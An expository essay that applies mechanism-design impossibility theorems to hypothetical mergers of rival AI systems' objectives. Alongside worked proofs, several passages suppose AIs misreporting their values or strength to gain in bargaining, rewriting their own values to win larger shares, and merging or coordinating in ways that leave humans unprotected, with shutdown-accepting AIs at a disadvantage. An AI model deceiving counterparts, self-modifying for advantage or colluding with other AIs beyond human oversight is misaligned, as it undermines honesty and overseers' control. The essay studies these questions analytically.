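# Mechanism-design impossibility theorems and the merging of rival AI agents' objectives

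## Merging two AIs' objectives as a bargain between parties with private information

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for reaching joint decisions among parties who know things about themselves that others cannot check, and who will lie if it benefits them. Its founders had markets, taxes and public works in mind. Some of its best-known results are impossibility theorems. Leonid Hurwicz, then Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, then Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite proved, under different conditions, that no rule can combine honesty with certain other desirable properties.

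The same problem arises in thinking about advanced AI. Two powerful AI systems with different goals might avoid a war by merging. They would agree on a joint utility function (a single objective that combines parts of both their goals), build a successor that maximises it, and hand over everything they own to that successor. Each knows its own goals and strength better than the other does, so whether they can agree on terms is a question in mechanism design.

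### The proposal

The most familiar version of the idea comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*. Humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. If the two fought, the loser would face destruction, both sides would divert resources from their goals to weapons, a hard-won victory would leave the winner vulnerable to a third party, and a losing superintelligence might find a way to destroy everything. Suppose the paperclip AI would win with 60% probability, and both sides know it. They could instead rewrite themselves into one successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander thought this better than splitting the universe by territory, because the merged AI could use matter suited to paperclips for paperclips wherever it lies,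 and would present a united front to outsiders. Although the essay came out on an April Fool's Day, Issawiki's commentary page, also titled *The Hour I First Believed*, takes the argument seriously and finds its account of such "value handshakes" broadly accurate.

Wei Dai had made the proposal earlier, in *trade or merge?* (2008), a post to the SL4 mailing list that began with a comparison to companies. Two firms that want to cooperate can trade, which involves the costs of haggling, contract enforcement and deals missed because each firm knows things the other doesn't. Or they can merge, which involves agency costs, the losses that come from relying on people with aims of their own. Dai argued that AIs could avoid agency costs by creating a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their two utility functions and transferring all their information and assets to it. Each would have to check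 the new AI only while it was being built, which seemed to Dai much easier than verifying what code an existing AI runs. A whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one this way.

Dai (2019) argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs that can merge need no laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans shouldn't count on such laws for protection, as the economist Robin Hanson had hoped they could. Dai also argued that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it could probably not merge with one that doesn't, which would put the safer design at a competitive disadvantage. Readers objected that a neural network may contain no explicit utility function to average. Dai replied that AIs could still negotiate over a successor whose values are a compromise. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) includes a version closer to present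 practice, in which AIs bargain over the "model spec", the document that sets out how a jointly trained successor should behave.

Dai's 2008 comparison counts haggling and asymmetric information among the costs of trade. Parties that merge still face both, but only once, when they negotiate the terms of the merger.

### What an efficient merger maximises

A utility function gives every outcome a number, and an agent that has one picks, from any set of options and gambles, whichever has the highest expected number. The scale is arbitrary: double all the numbers and the agent behaves exactly as before. A 60 from one AI and a 70 from another therefore have no common unit until somebody fixes an exchange rate. The weights in a joint utility function do that job:

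*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂

The rest of the discussion uses an example with two galaxies, one large and one small. Each galaxy must be used entirely for one purpose. Both AIs value controlling both galaxies at 100 and controlling neither at 0. The paperclip AI values the large galaxy at 60 and the small one at 40, while the thumbtack AI values them at 70 and 30.

| Large galaxy | Small galaxy | Paperclip AI | Thumbtack AI | Joint utility, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Joint utility, weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
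|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Paperclips | 100 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Paperclips | Thumbtacks | 60 | 30 | 45 | 48 |
| Thumbtacks | Paperclips | 40 | 70 | 55 | 52 |
| Thumbtacks | Thumbtacks | 0 | 100 | 50 | 40 |

The parties can also draw lots between these allocations, which makes every outcome between the four points available. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which neither side can gain unless the other loses. Here it consists of two straight segments, from (0, 100) to (40, 70) and from (40, 70) to (100, 0). The second row of the table lies below the frontier. A lottery that gives the paperclip AI everything with probability 1/3, and only the small galaxy otherwise, is also worth 60 to the paperclip AI but leaves the thumbtack AI with about 47 instead of 30.

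*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a short proof that every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the two parties' utilities. Because an agent may toss a coin at the outset to choose among policies, the set of achievable utility pairs is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Every point on the frontier of a convex set has a straight line through it with the entire set on one side. The slope of that line fixes a ratio of weights, and no achievable pair has a higher weighted sum than the frontier point. Conversely, any policy that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is efficient, because an outcome that was better for one side and no worse for the other would have a higher sum.

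The weighted sum is usually credited to Harsanyi (1955), who derived it differently in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi assumed that a group and each of its members satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that the group agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that this makes the weights the same in every state of the world. The result also assumes shared beliefs. Critch and Russell show that when the parties predict different things, an efficient successor has to shift weight over time towards whichever party's predictions come true.

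Weights are easy to confuse with shares. If the successor in the example uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4, to match Alexander's odds, it turns both galaxies into paperclips, because 60 is the highest figure in the last column. The thumbtack AI would do better to fight. If a war would destroy half of everything, fighting is worth 20 to the thumbtack AI, which has a 40% chance of winning, and 30 to the paperclip AI, which has a 60% chance. These two values are the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if there is no deal.

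The two AIs also can't fix this by fine-tuning the weights. Any ratio between 3:4 and 7:6 produces the split worth 40 and 70. Above 7:6, the paperclip AI takes everything. At exactly 7:6, the successor is indifferent between those two outcomes and every point between them, so it can't be relied on to choose any particular one. If the parties want a point in between, they have to toss a coin with agreed odds to decide what the successor will pursue.

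Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, gives a starker case. Each AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise, so an even split is worthless to both. A successor that maximises the sum of their utilities will pursue whichever goal is slightly more likely to succeed, and the other AI, foreseeing this, will refuse to merge. Both could accept a roughly even chance of each goal. Dai saw a difficulty for standard decision theory here, because an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to the better of its two prizes. On the Alignment Forum, the commenter cousin_it offers a reading that seems tidier. In this reading, where the Pareto frontier is flat, a coin toss decides which expected-utility maximiser the parties build, and where it curves, they need no coin. The loser of the toss would want to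 back out afterwards.

### Choosing the deal and enforcing it

Efficiency requires the parties to choose a point on the Pareto frontier, but it doesn't determine which one. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) observes that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open how to choose the weights. The parties must still bargain over which point to pick, and they need enforcement to make sure that nobody cheats in reaching it.

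Commenters on Dai's 2019 post disagreed about whether bargaining or enforcement is harder. One saw bargaining as a big obstacle to human cooperation, as when children fight over a toy, couples argue over the dishes, or countries go to war. The commenter saw no specific reason why AIs would find it easier. Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger part of the problem. Large companies lose a great deal to shirking, monitoring, infighting and red tape, and although everyone in them might gladly agree to stop, nobody can enforce the agreement. Academics chase publications because a rule that rewards papers is easier to enforce than one that rewards work on the most important problems.

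The commenter used war as the test case, reasoning that two sides fight only if they lack common knowledge of who would win. Otherwise they would go straight to the result and avoid the cost of fighting. Dai replied with an example in which both countries know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. If they can enforce agreements, they roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting, and each saves the $1 trillion. If they can't, A attacks even after losing the roll, so agreeing to roll raises B's chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99.

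The example shows that common knowledge of the odds is not enough for peace. Because it assumes both countries know the 0.9 figure, it doesn't show that enforcement would be enough if the odds were private information. In a merger, if joint construction works as Dai described it, enforcement is no longer a problem, because the original AIs have no assets left to cheat with after the handover. The bargaining problem remains, and the impossibility theorems show that it can make some mutually beneficial deals fail even with perfect enforcement.

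### What the 60–40 story takes for granted

Alexander's two AIs know and agree on the odds of victory. Without this shared knowledge, neither could tell whether the mix should be 60–40 or 40–60, and each would have a motive to push the figure in its own favor.

Each AI might have private information about its values, its strength, and how much it would lose in a war. Suppose the successor will maximise the equally weighted sum of the values the two AIs report. If both report honestly, the paperclip AI gets the small galaxy, which it values at 40, and the thumbtack AI gets the large one, which it values at 70. If the paperclip AI instead claims to value the large galaxy at 80 and the small one at 20, the reported sum is highest when it gets the large one, which it actually values at 60. The thumbtack AI then gets only 30, and the true total falls from 110 to 90. Similarly, if the odds of the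 coin follow each side's declared chance of victory, an AI with a hidden weakness has no reason to disclose it. An AI that would lose little in a war can also hold out for more, so every AI would like to appear to have little to lose.

Superintelligences would not necessarily see through each other, even with the powers of prediction that Alexander's story relies on. Each would be trying to read a mind about as capable of concealment as it is of detection. Training records and past behaviour might allow a good guess, but an AI could still lie within that guess's margin of error.

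*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of failures among interacting AI systems, includes this kind of bargaining breakdown. Agents may be unsure how much their counterparts value a possible agreement, what outside options those counterparts have, or what they believe about others. Each agent then weighs the reward of a bolder demand against the risk of refusal, and sometimes the demands are incompatible. Because the problem comes from incentives rather than a lack of ability, Hammond and colleagues warn that general advances in AI may not solve it by default. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, by contrast, leaves out private information as a simplification, on the expectation that including it would not qualitatively change which interventions look most promising.

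### Mechanisms, and what one might ask of them

In economics, a party's *type* is all its private information that matters to the bargain. The paperclip AI's type includes its 60 and 40, the state of its arsenal, and what it would lose in a war. A *mechanism* is any rule or protocol that turns the parties' messages into an outcome. The definition comes from Hurwicz. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes his idea as a communication system in which participants send messages to one another or to a central office, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. Mechanisms include both the rule "Report your values, and the successor will maximise the sum" and a year of haggling with threats and walkouts.

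Economists judge mechanisms by a handful of conditions, and the theorems are about which of them can hold together.

| Condition | Meaning | In the two-galaxy merger |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-strategy incentive compatible, or strategy-proof | Honest reporting is best for each party whatever the others report | A coin toss with fixed odds for both galaxies passes, because no report affects it |
| Bayesian incentive compatible | Honest reporting is best on average for each party if the others are honest | A false 80 may pay against some thumbtack AIs, so long as it loses at least as much, on average, against the rest |
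| Ex post efficient | Given the true types, no other outcome is better for one party and no worse for the rest | The successor never gives the large galaxy to paperclips and the small one to thumbtacks when the true values are those in the example |
| Voluntary participation, or interim individual rationality | Each party, knowing its own type but not the other's, expects to do at least as well as by refusing | A thumbtack AI that expects 20 from war signs only if the deal is worth at least 20 to it, averaged over the paperclip AIs it might be facing |
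| Budget balance | The mechanism needs no outside subsidy and wastes no resources | Nobody supplies a third galaxy to reward candour, and nobody burns stars to punish a suspected lie |

A strategy-proof mechanism is also Bayesian incentive compatible, since a report that is best in every case is best on average. The reverse does not hold, and economists turned to the Bayesian condition largely because so few mechanisms satisfy the stricter one. But the Bayesian condition requires the designer to know what each party believes about the other's type, because those beliefs determine whether an honest report is best on average.

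### The revelation principle

According to the *revelation principle*, whatever any protocol achieves in equilibrium, the parties could also achieve by stating their types to a mediator, under a rule that makes honesty an equilibrium. An equilibrium here is a set of strategies from which no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The principle leaves a superintelligence little room to escape an impossibility theorem by inventing a cleverer protocol, even one with hundreds of rounds, sealed bids and staged concessions.

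The proof starts with any protocol and any equilibrium of it. In that equilibrium, an AI of type *t* follows some plan of messages, *m*(*t*), which may include bluffs and exaggerations. Now suppose each AI instead reports its type to a machine, which works out the messages an AI of that type would have sent, feeds them into the original protocol, and carries out the result. If an AI of type *t* reports *t′*, the machine plays *m*(*t′*) on its behalf. But the AI could have played *m*(*t′*) itself in the original protocol, and *m*(*t*) served it at least as well. So it gains nothing by lying to the machine, and honest reports lead to the same outcome as the original protocol. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes the mediator as lying on each party's behalf, so a party that lied to the mediator would only be lying to itself and would gain nothing.

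Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle, for dominant strategies, in 1973. Several economists then independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium, and Myerson later extended it to protocols with many stages and to parties whose actions others can't observe.

The revelation principle makes it possible to prove an impossibility without checking every protocol. If no rule that asks for types and rewards honesty can be both efficient and voluntary, then no protocol of any kind can be, including those nobody has thought of yet. The argument doesn't depend on the agents' intelligence, because a cleverer negotiator may find a better strategy *m*(*t*), but the machine will then play that strategy for it. Assuming a trustworthy mediator doesn't weaken the result either, since two AIs that can't reach an outcome with a perfect mediator won't reach it without one. Hammond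 and colleagues suggest that stronger AI agents might overcome the computational limits that have hampered the principle in practice. That would let them run honest mechanisms that are now too complex to use, but it would not enlarge the set of outcomes that such mechanisms can reach.

The principle guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium. The same mechanism may have other, worse equilibria that the parties could end up in, a problem that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Eric Maskin with first solving in general. The proof also assumes that an AI of type *t* can send the messages that type *t′* would send. This holds in ordinary negotiation, because talk is easy to fake. But if the protocol has each AI open its source code to inspection, a weak AI may be unable to send what a strong one would, in which case that step of the proof fails.

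## Hurwicz's theorem: honest reports, efficiency and voluntary exchange

Hurwicz's theorem grew out of a debate about socialism in the 1940s, when Oskar Lange, Abba Lerner, Friedrich Hayek and other economists disputed whether a central planner could gather information scattered among many people and use it as well as a market does. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, credit Hurwicz with starting from the results he wanted and asking whether any procedure could produce them, rather than taking a procedure and studying its results, as was usual. In 1972 he proved that no procedure can guarantee honest reports, efficiency and voluntary exchange together.

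### The theorem

Hurwicz's theorem concerns pure exchange economies, in which the parties own fixed stocks of goods and can only redistribute them. A rule divides up the goods according to the preferences each party reports. *Inefficiency of strategy-proof rules for pure exchange economies* (Serizawa, 2002) restates Hurwicz's result, which covers two parties and two goods. No rule can be strategy-proof, Pareto efficient and individually rational at once if the parties' possible preferences include a wide enough class of "classical" ones. Preferences are classical if they have no sudden jumps, more of any good is always better, and a blend of two equally good bundles is better than either.

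A rule is individually rational if no party ends up with a bundle it likes less than its *endowment*, the goods it started with. This is stricter than interim voluntary participation because it must hold for every possible counterpart, not just on average.

Hurwicz defined incentive compatibility as honest reports forming a Nash equilibrium whatever the parties' true preferences are, so that each party's honest report is a best reply to the other's. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) point out in *Implementation Theory* that this is equivalent to strategy-proofness. Any report B might send would be honest for some possible preferences of B, so if honesty is a best reply for A whenever B is honest, it is a best reply to every report B could send.

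A pure exchange economy resembles a merger because it has no money. If utility is quasi-linear, meaning that it is the value of the outcome plus money and every unit of money is worth the same, a designer can use payments to make honesty a dominant strategy. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves showed this in the early 1970s, surprising economists who had thought it impossible, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Each party pays a sum that depends on how its report affects everyone else, although the payments generally don't balance. Two AIs that own everything between them have no such money. They can compensate each other only with hardware, energy or territory, and the less an AI has left of any of these, the more it values each unit.

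In a merger, the endowment is what each AI would keep without a deal. Hurwicz assumed that endowments are secure. If one AI could seize the other's property, the disagreement point would replace the endowment. The model also assumes that each AI cares only about the resources devoted to its own goal. If both wanted the same thing, such as an undamaged Earth, that would be a public good. John Ledyard and John Roberts proved an analogous theorem for public goods in 1974.

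### Two AIs and two resources

Suppose A owns one unit of resource *x*, say metal, and B owns one unit of resource *y*, say energy. Their utilities, for the amounts each can devote to its own goal, are

A: *a* ln *x* + (1 − *a*) ln *y*

B: *b* ln *x* + (1 − *b*) ln *y*

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much A cares about metal relative to energy, and *b* does the same for B. Each AI knows its own number and reports it. Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of a resource is worth less than the one before, and having none is disastrous, so both AIs are keen to trade.

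The reports go into a simulated competitive market, which finds the price at which supply equals demand. An AI with this kind of utility spends a fixed fraction of its wealth on metal, *a* for A and *b* for B. If energy costs 1 per unit and metal costs *p*, A's wealth is *p*, so it keeps *a* units of its metal, and B's wealth is 1, so it buys *b*/*p* units. The two amounts must add up to the one unit of metal that exists, so *p* = *b*/(1 − *a*). A spends the rest of its wealth, (1 − *a*)*p* = *b*, on energy. So A receives (*a*, *b*), and B receives (1 − *a*, 1 − *b*).

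Now let the true values be *a* = *b* = 0.5. The last two columns of the table give √(*xy*), which ranks bundles the same way the true utilities do.

| Reports | A receives | B receives | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A claims 0.9, B honest | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| A honest, B claims 0.1 | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.22 | 0.67 |
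| A claims 0.9, B claims 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A's report affects only how much metal A keeps, so A gains by exaggerating how much it values metal, whatever B does. B likewise gains by exaggerating how much it values energy. There is also no reason to stop at 0.9. With claims of 0.99 and 0.01, the AIs trade almost nothing and each ends up with a value of about 0.10. Because exaggerating benefits each AI whatever the other reports, the market rule isn't Bayesian incentive compatible either. An AI that could rewrite its own values so that *a* really was 0.9 would get the larger bundle without lying.

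The same example applies to a merger. A successor that maximises a weighted sum of the two reported utilities produces the market outcome if the weights of A and B are in the ratio *b* : (1 − *a*). With honest reports, this ratio is 1:1. If only A lies, it rises to 5:1. If B lies too, it returns to 1:1, but the successor then maximises the sum of two utility functions that neither AI has.

Fixing the weights at 1:1 in advance still leaves A with a reason to lie. Under this rule, A receives *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the metal and (1 − *a*)/(2 − *a* − *b*) of the energy. Suppose the true values are *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2. If A reports honestly, it gets about 0.71 of the metal and 0.38 of the energy. If it reports 0.4 instead, it gets 0.67 and 0.43, which it prefers. The gain is smaller than under the market rule, and the lie goes in the opposite direction, since A now does better by pretending to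 be more like B.

### Why other rules fail too

Take any rule that is efficient and individually rational, and let both AIs truly have *a* = *b* = 0.5. Efficiency then requires each AI to hold metal and energy in equal amounts, so A gets some bundle (*t*, *t*) and B gets (1 − *t*, 1 − *t*). One of them gets no more than half of each. Say it is A. (If it is B, the same argument works with the roles swapped.)

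Suppose A claims that its utility is 2*x* + *y*, so that a unit of metal is always worth two units of energy to it. The rule has to pick a division that is efficient for this claimed utility and B's real one. B must therefore also be willing to swap two units of energy for one of metal, which happens when it holds twice as much energy as metal, (*s*, 2*s*). A then gets (1 − *s*, 1 − 2*s*), which is worth 3 − 4*s* by its claimed utility. A's endowment of one unit of metal is worth 2 by that utility, so individual rationality requires *s* to be at most 1/4. (Some divisions that give A no energy are also efficient, but by its claimed utility they are worth less than its endowment.) A therefore ends up with at least 0.75 of the metal and 0.5 of the energy, which is better for it than anything it could have got by reporting honestly.

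Lecture slides by Schwartz (2016), in *Information in networked world*, prove the theorem with the same two kinds of utility and slightly different endowments. A linear utility is a borderline member of the classical class, but the proof also works with a very slightly curved one. By the revelation principle, the result extends to any form of negotiation in which every party has a dominant strategy.

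### Dropping the right to refuse

A's lie works because A is entitled to a deal at least as good as its endowment, and it can exaggerate how good its endowment is. It would not help for two AIs to give up the right to refuse by binding themselves in advance to whatever the rule decides. Zhou (1990), in *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies*, proved that with two parties and two or more goods, every efficient and strategy-proof rule gives everything to the same party, whatever the reports. Such a dictatorship is strategy-proof because no report affects the outcome, and efficient because any change would hurt the dictator. The other AI would get nothing, so it would have little reason to agree to the rule.

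Zhou's theorem allows for all classical preferences, but real parties may have a narrower range. *Strategy-proof Allocation for Restricted Economic Domains* (Schummer, 1997) shows that efficient and strategy-proof rules must still be dictatorial when preferences are homothetic, meaning that they depend on the proportions of goods and not on the scale, and also when they are linear. With two goods, four possible linear preferences are enough to produce this result, while three or fewer preferences leave room for efficient and strategy-proof rules that aren't dictatorial.

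The linear case includes the two galaxies if the AIs can draw lots, because a galaxy can then be divided into chances, such as a 30% chance of getting it. The paperclip AI's expected utility is 60 times its chance of the large galaxy plus 40 times its chance of the small one. If each AI might have any of four such ratios between the galaxies' values, an efficient and strategy-proof rule must give one of them both galaxies for certain. A fair coin toss for everything is strategy-proof and worth 50 to each AI, but it is inefficient in the sense used in Schummer's theorem. A lottery that gives the paperclip AI everything with probability 1/6, and only the small galaxy otherwise, is also worth 50 to the paperclip AI but about 58 to the thumbtack AI. The theorem's definition of efficiency compares lotteries before they are drawn, so the coin toss is inefficient even though no one could improve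 on the result after the coin has landed.

The version most relevant to superintelligent negotiators may be the one in Momi's (2011) *Note on social choice allocation in exchange economies with Cobb-Douglas preferences*, which builds on a 2008 proof by Kazuhiko Hashimoto. For utilities of exactly the form used for metal and energy, dictatorship remains the only possibility even if each party already knows the other's preferences to within an arbitrarily small margin.

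The proof begins with the fact that in an efficient division, both parties trade off the goods at the same rate, so a tiny reallocation that hurts B benefits A. If A could change B's utility by adjusting its report, some small adjustment would lower B's utility, and A would gain by lying. So under an efficient and strategy-proof rule, neither party's report can affect the other's utility. (The market rule violates this condition, since A's false report of 0.9 cuts B's value from 0.50 to 0.22.) Momi then shows that if both parties receive something, some B with slightly different preferences would get a bundle it likes better by reporting the original B's preferences instead of its own. That contradicts strategy-proofness, so the rule must give one party everything.

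Momi's theorem is about perfect efficiency, though, and near-efficiency is easy to achieve when the margin is small. If A knows that *b* lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and B knows the same of *a*, they can ignore reports, split both resources equally and lose almost nothing.

The conclusion is slightly weaker with more parties. Serizawa extended Hurwicz's original theorem to any finite number of parties and goods, and proved that it still holds if equal treatment of parties with identical preferences replaces individual rationality. Serizawa and Weymark (2002), in *Efficient Strategy-Proof Exchange and Minimum Consumption Guarantees*, weakened the condition further, proving that no efficient and strategy-proof rule can guarantee everyone a minimum bundle, however small.

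With three or more parties, a rule can be efficient and strategy-proof without having a fixed dictator. Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein constructed one in 1981 in which one party's preferences determine which of the others gets everything. According to *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods* (Momi, 2017), every such rule gives everything to a single party if there are at least as many goods as parties. It was still an open question whether this holds when the parties outnumber the goods. Momi also notes an exception for two parties. Antonio Nicolò showed in 2004 that a rule can be efficient, strategy-proof and not dictatorial when each party needs the goods in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe. An AI that builds one standard device out of metal and energy might fit that description, but one that can substitute between resources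 wouldn't.

### Trading at a fixed rate

Parties that insist on honest reports can still trade, but not efficiently. Jackson and Barbera (1995), in *Strategy-Proof Exchange*, found that strategy-proof rules allow trade only in a finite number of proportions set in advance.

Under the simplest such rule, A and B swap metal for energy one for one, and the amount they trade is the smaller of the two amounts they ask for. A wants to sell 1 − *a* units of metal, and B wants to buy *b*. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, they swap half a unit and reach the efficient outcome. A can no longer gain by claiming that *a* is 0.9, because that would shrink the trade and leave A with 0.9 units of metal and 0.1 units of energy.

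But suppose that *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5. A wants to sell only 0.2, so A ends up with (0.8, 0.2) and B with (0.2, 0.8). B is still short of metal, and both AIs would gain if A sold another 0.1 of metal for 0.2 of energy. The rule has to forbid this second trade, because if A expected a better price in a second round, it would hold back in the first. The AIs would therefore need to commit to forgoing a trade that both can see would benefit them.

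### If each AI knows the other's preferences

Strategy-proofness is a severe standard because honesty must be a best response even to reports that no sensible counterpart would send. One alternative is the weaker Bayesian condition. Another is to assume that the parties already know each other's preferences, as two superintelligences might after studying each other closely. Nash equilibrium is then a natural standard, and the prospects for efficient, voluntary exchange are much better.

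Maskin worked out what is possible under this assumption in a paper that circulated from 1977. The designer still doesn't know the parties' preferences, but can ask each party to report everyone's. With at least three parties, the designer can disregard a lone dissenter, so nobody gains by lying when the others are honest. But this also makes a shared lie an equilibrium, because nobody gains by dissenting from it. Maskin's theorem identifies the rules for which a cleverer mechanism can eliminate the bad equilibria. Such a rule must be *monotonic*. This means that if the rule chooses an outcome, and preferences then change without that outcome falling behind any alternative in anyone's ranking, the rule must still choose it. With three or more parties, monotonicity is also sufficient when combined with "no veto power", the condition that a single party can't block an outcome that all the others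 rank first. The competitive market qualifies after a small modification, so three or more AIs that know each other's preferences could reach the efficient outcomes that Hurwicz's theorem rules out.

With two parties, there is no majority to expose a liar. Suppose that A and B each state both numbers, *a* and *b*. If their statements match, they get the market outcome. If not, a machine destroys all the metal and energy. Honesty is an equilibrium, but so are many shared lies. If A is certain to state 0.9 and 0.5, B's best reply is to agree and accept (0.1, 0.5), because otherwise it gets nothing. The threat also has to be believable. After a mismatch, both AIs would rather renegotiate than lose the resources, and Maskin and Sjostrom warn that mechanisms of this kind stop working when the parties can renegotiate. This problem is harder to solve with two parties than with three or more. A machine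 that neither AI could stop would make the threat believable, but then one corrupted message could trigger the destruction of all the resources.

Two AIs that actually know each other's preferences may not need a mechanism to elicit them. Maskin's designer is an outsider who doesn't know the agents' preferences, whereas the AIs would be designing their own successor and could write an efficient joint utility function directly into it. They would still have to negotiate the weights, but neither could gain by misreporting its values.

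Postlewaite and Schmeidler doubt that Maskin's mechanisms would work in practice, even where the theory applies. The mechanisms are highly discontinuous, so the slightest deviation by one party can lead to a terrible outcome for all. They also require preferences to be common knowledge, and modelling the parties' uncertainty leads to mechanisms with the same discontinuity. In one version for exchange economies, a party that plays its equilibrium strategy can lose its entire endowment because someone else didn't. In 1978 Postlewaite and Schmeidler had analysed a smoother mechanism, in which a party can always protect its endowment. However, it has equilibria close to the market outcome only when there are many traders, and it has other equilibria in which nobody trades. As far as they knew in 2018, nobody had established whether any mechanism could produce competitive outcomes in Nash equilibrium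 while guaranteeing each party that plays its equilibrium strategy at least the value of its endowment.

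## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and the choice of a joint objective

Hurwicz's theorem is about two parties dividing goods, where each cares only about its own share. A merger also produces a single successor with a single objective, which the parties can't divide. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem involves no goods, prices or endowments and applies to choices from any list of options, including a list of candidate joint objectives.

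### Three candidate objectives

Suppose A and B are considering three objectives for their successor: A's goal alone, B's goal alone, and a compromise. Each AI's utility runs from 0 for its least favourite objective to 1 for its favourite.

| Objective | Worth to A | Worth to B | 0.6·A + 0.4·B | The same sum if A reports 0.3 for the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's goal | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
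| B's goal | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Compromise | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

When both agents report their values honestly, the rule with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 selects the compromise. If A claims that the compromise is worth only 0.3 to it, the rule selects A's goal, and A gets 1 instead of 0.8.

A doesn't need to know anything about B to do this. If A reports 0 for everything except its own goal, that goal scores at least 0.6, and no report from B can raise another objective above 0.4. A can therefore get its own goal chosen whenever its weight is above one half. B's own goal can never win, so B does best to overstate the value of the compromise, but this doesn't change the outcome if A reports 0 for everything but its own goal.

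### The theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that changing the rule won't solve this problem. Gibbard (1977) states the result precisely in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. Any rule that turns the parties' rankings into a single option, without using chance, has at least one of three defects: some party can gain by lying, the rule can produce only two outcomes, or it is dictatorial, meaning that one party always gets its favourite among the possible outcomes.

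The theorem assumes that at least three objectives are attainable, that each party might rank them in any order, and that the rule is deterministic. It also applies beyond voting, because Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that no nontrivial deterministic protocol gives every player a dominant strategy whatever the players want.

Asking for utility numbers instead of rankings doesn't help a deterministic rule. Suppose A could change the chosen objective by altering its numbers without changing its ranking. A would prefer the same result under either set of numbers, so it would always report the numbers that produced it.

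The theorem also applies to rules that pick only one option. Kenneth Arrow's earlier impossibility theorem concerns rules that must rank every option for the group, but a group often needs only to pick one, as Demuynck (2026) points out in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*. A joint utility function does rank every option, and Eberl and Lederer (2026) found in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* that a rule for combining rankings into one can't be strategy-proof and also always respect majorities.

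### A proof for two parties

The proof starts with a strategy-proof rule that can produce any of three or more objectives. The first step is to show that if both AIs prefer *y* to *z*, the rule never produces *z*.

Suppose the rule chose *z* when both AIs preferred *y* to *z*. If A switches to a report that ranks *y* first and *z* second, the result must still be *z*. If it became *y*, an A with the old ranking would gain by submitting the new one. If it became anything else, an A with the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. The same argument applies when B switches, so the rule chooses *z* even when both AIs rank *y* first and *z* second. But *y* is attainable, so some pair of reports produces it. If the AIs switch from that pair, one at a time, to ranking *y* first and *z* second, the result must remain *y*, because otherwise an AI that truly ranks *y* first would gain by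 going back to its old report. The rule would then have to choose both *y* and *z* for the same reports, which is impossible.

For the second step, let A rank *x* first and *y* second, while B ranks *y* first and *x* second. By the first step, the rule chooses *x* or *y*. Suppose it chooses *x*. Now let B move *x* to the bottom of its ranking. The rule can't choose a third objective, because both AIs prefer *y*. It can't choose *y* either, because B could then have gained by submitting this new ranking when it held its original one. So the rule still chooses *x*. No other report from B can change this result, because B would then gain by submitting that report when it ranks *x* last. The rule must also choose *x* if A has any other ranking with *x* at the top, because otherwise A would gain by submitting the ranking above. A can therefore force *x*, meaning that it gets *x* whenever it ranks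 *x* first, whatever B reports.

If the rule had chosen *y* at the start, the same argument would show that B can force *y*. So for any two different objectives, either A can force the first or B can force the second.

Suppose A can force *x*. Then B can't force *y* or *z*, because the rule can't select two outcomes at once. Since B can't force *z*, the result applied to *y* and *z* shows that A can force *y*. Since B can't force *y*, the result applied to *z* and *y* shows that A can force *z*. A can therefore force every outcome, which makes it a dictator.

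The last step needs a third objective. With only two, the rule "choose *x* unless both prefer *y*" is strategy-proof and has no dictator.

### Adding chance

Dropping the third premise allows lotteries. Gibbard's 1977 paper shows that every strategy-proof rule that turns rankings into lotteries is a mixture, with fixed odds, of rules in which only one party's report has any effect and rules in which only two predetermined objectives can win. If there are at least three objectives, requiring that the rule never choose one when both parties prefer another rules out the second type, because both parties might prefer a third objective to either of the two. That leaves random dictatorship, which picks one party by a lottery with fixed odds and carries out its favourite objective.

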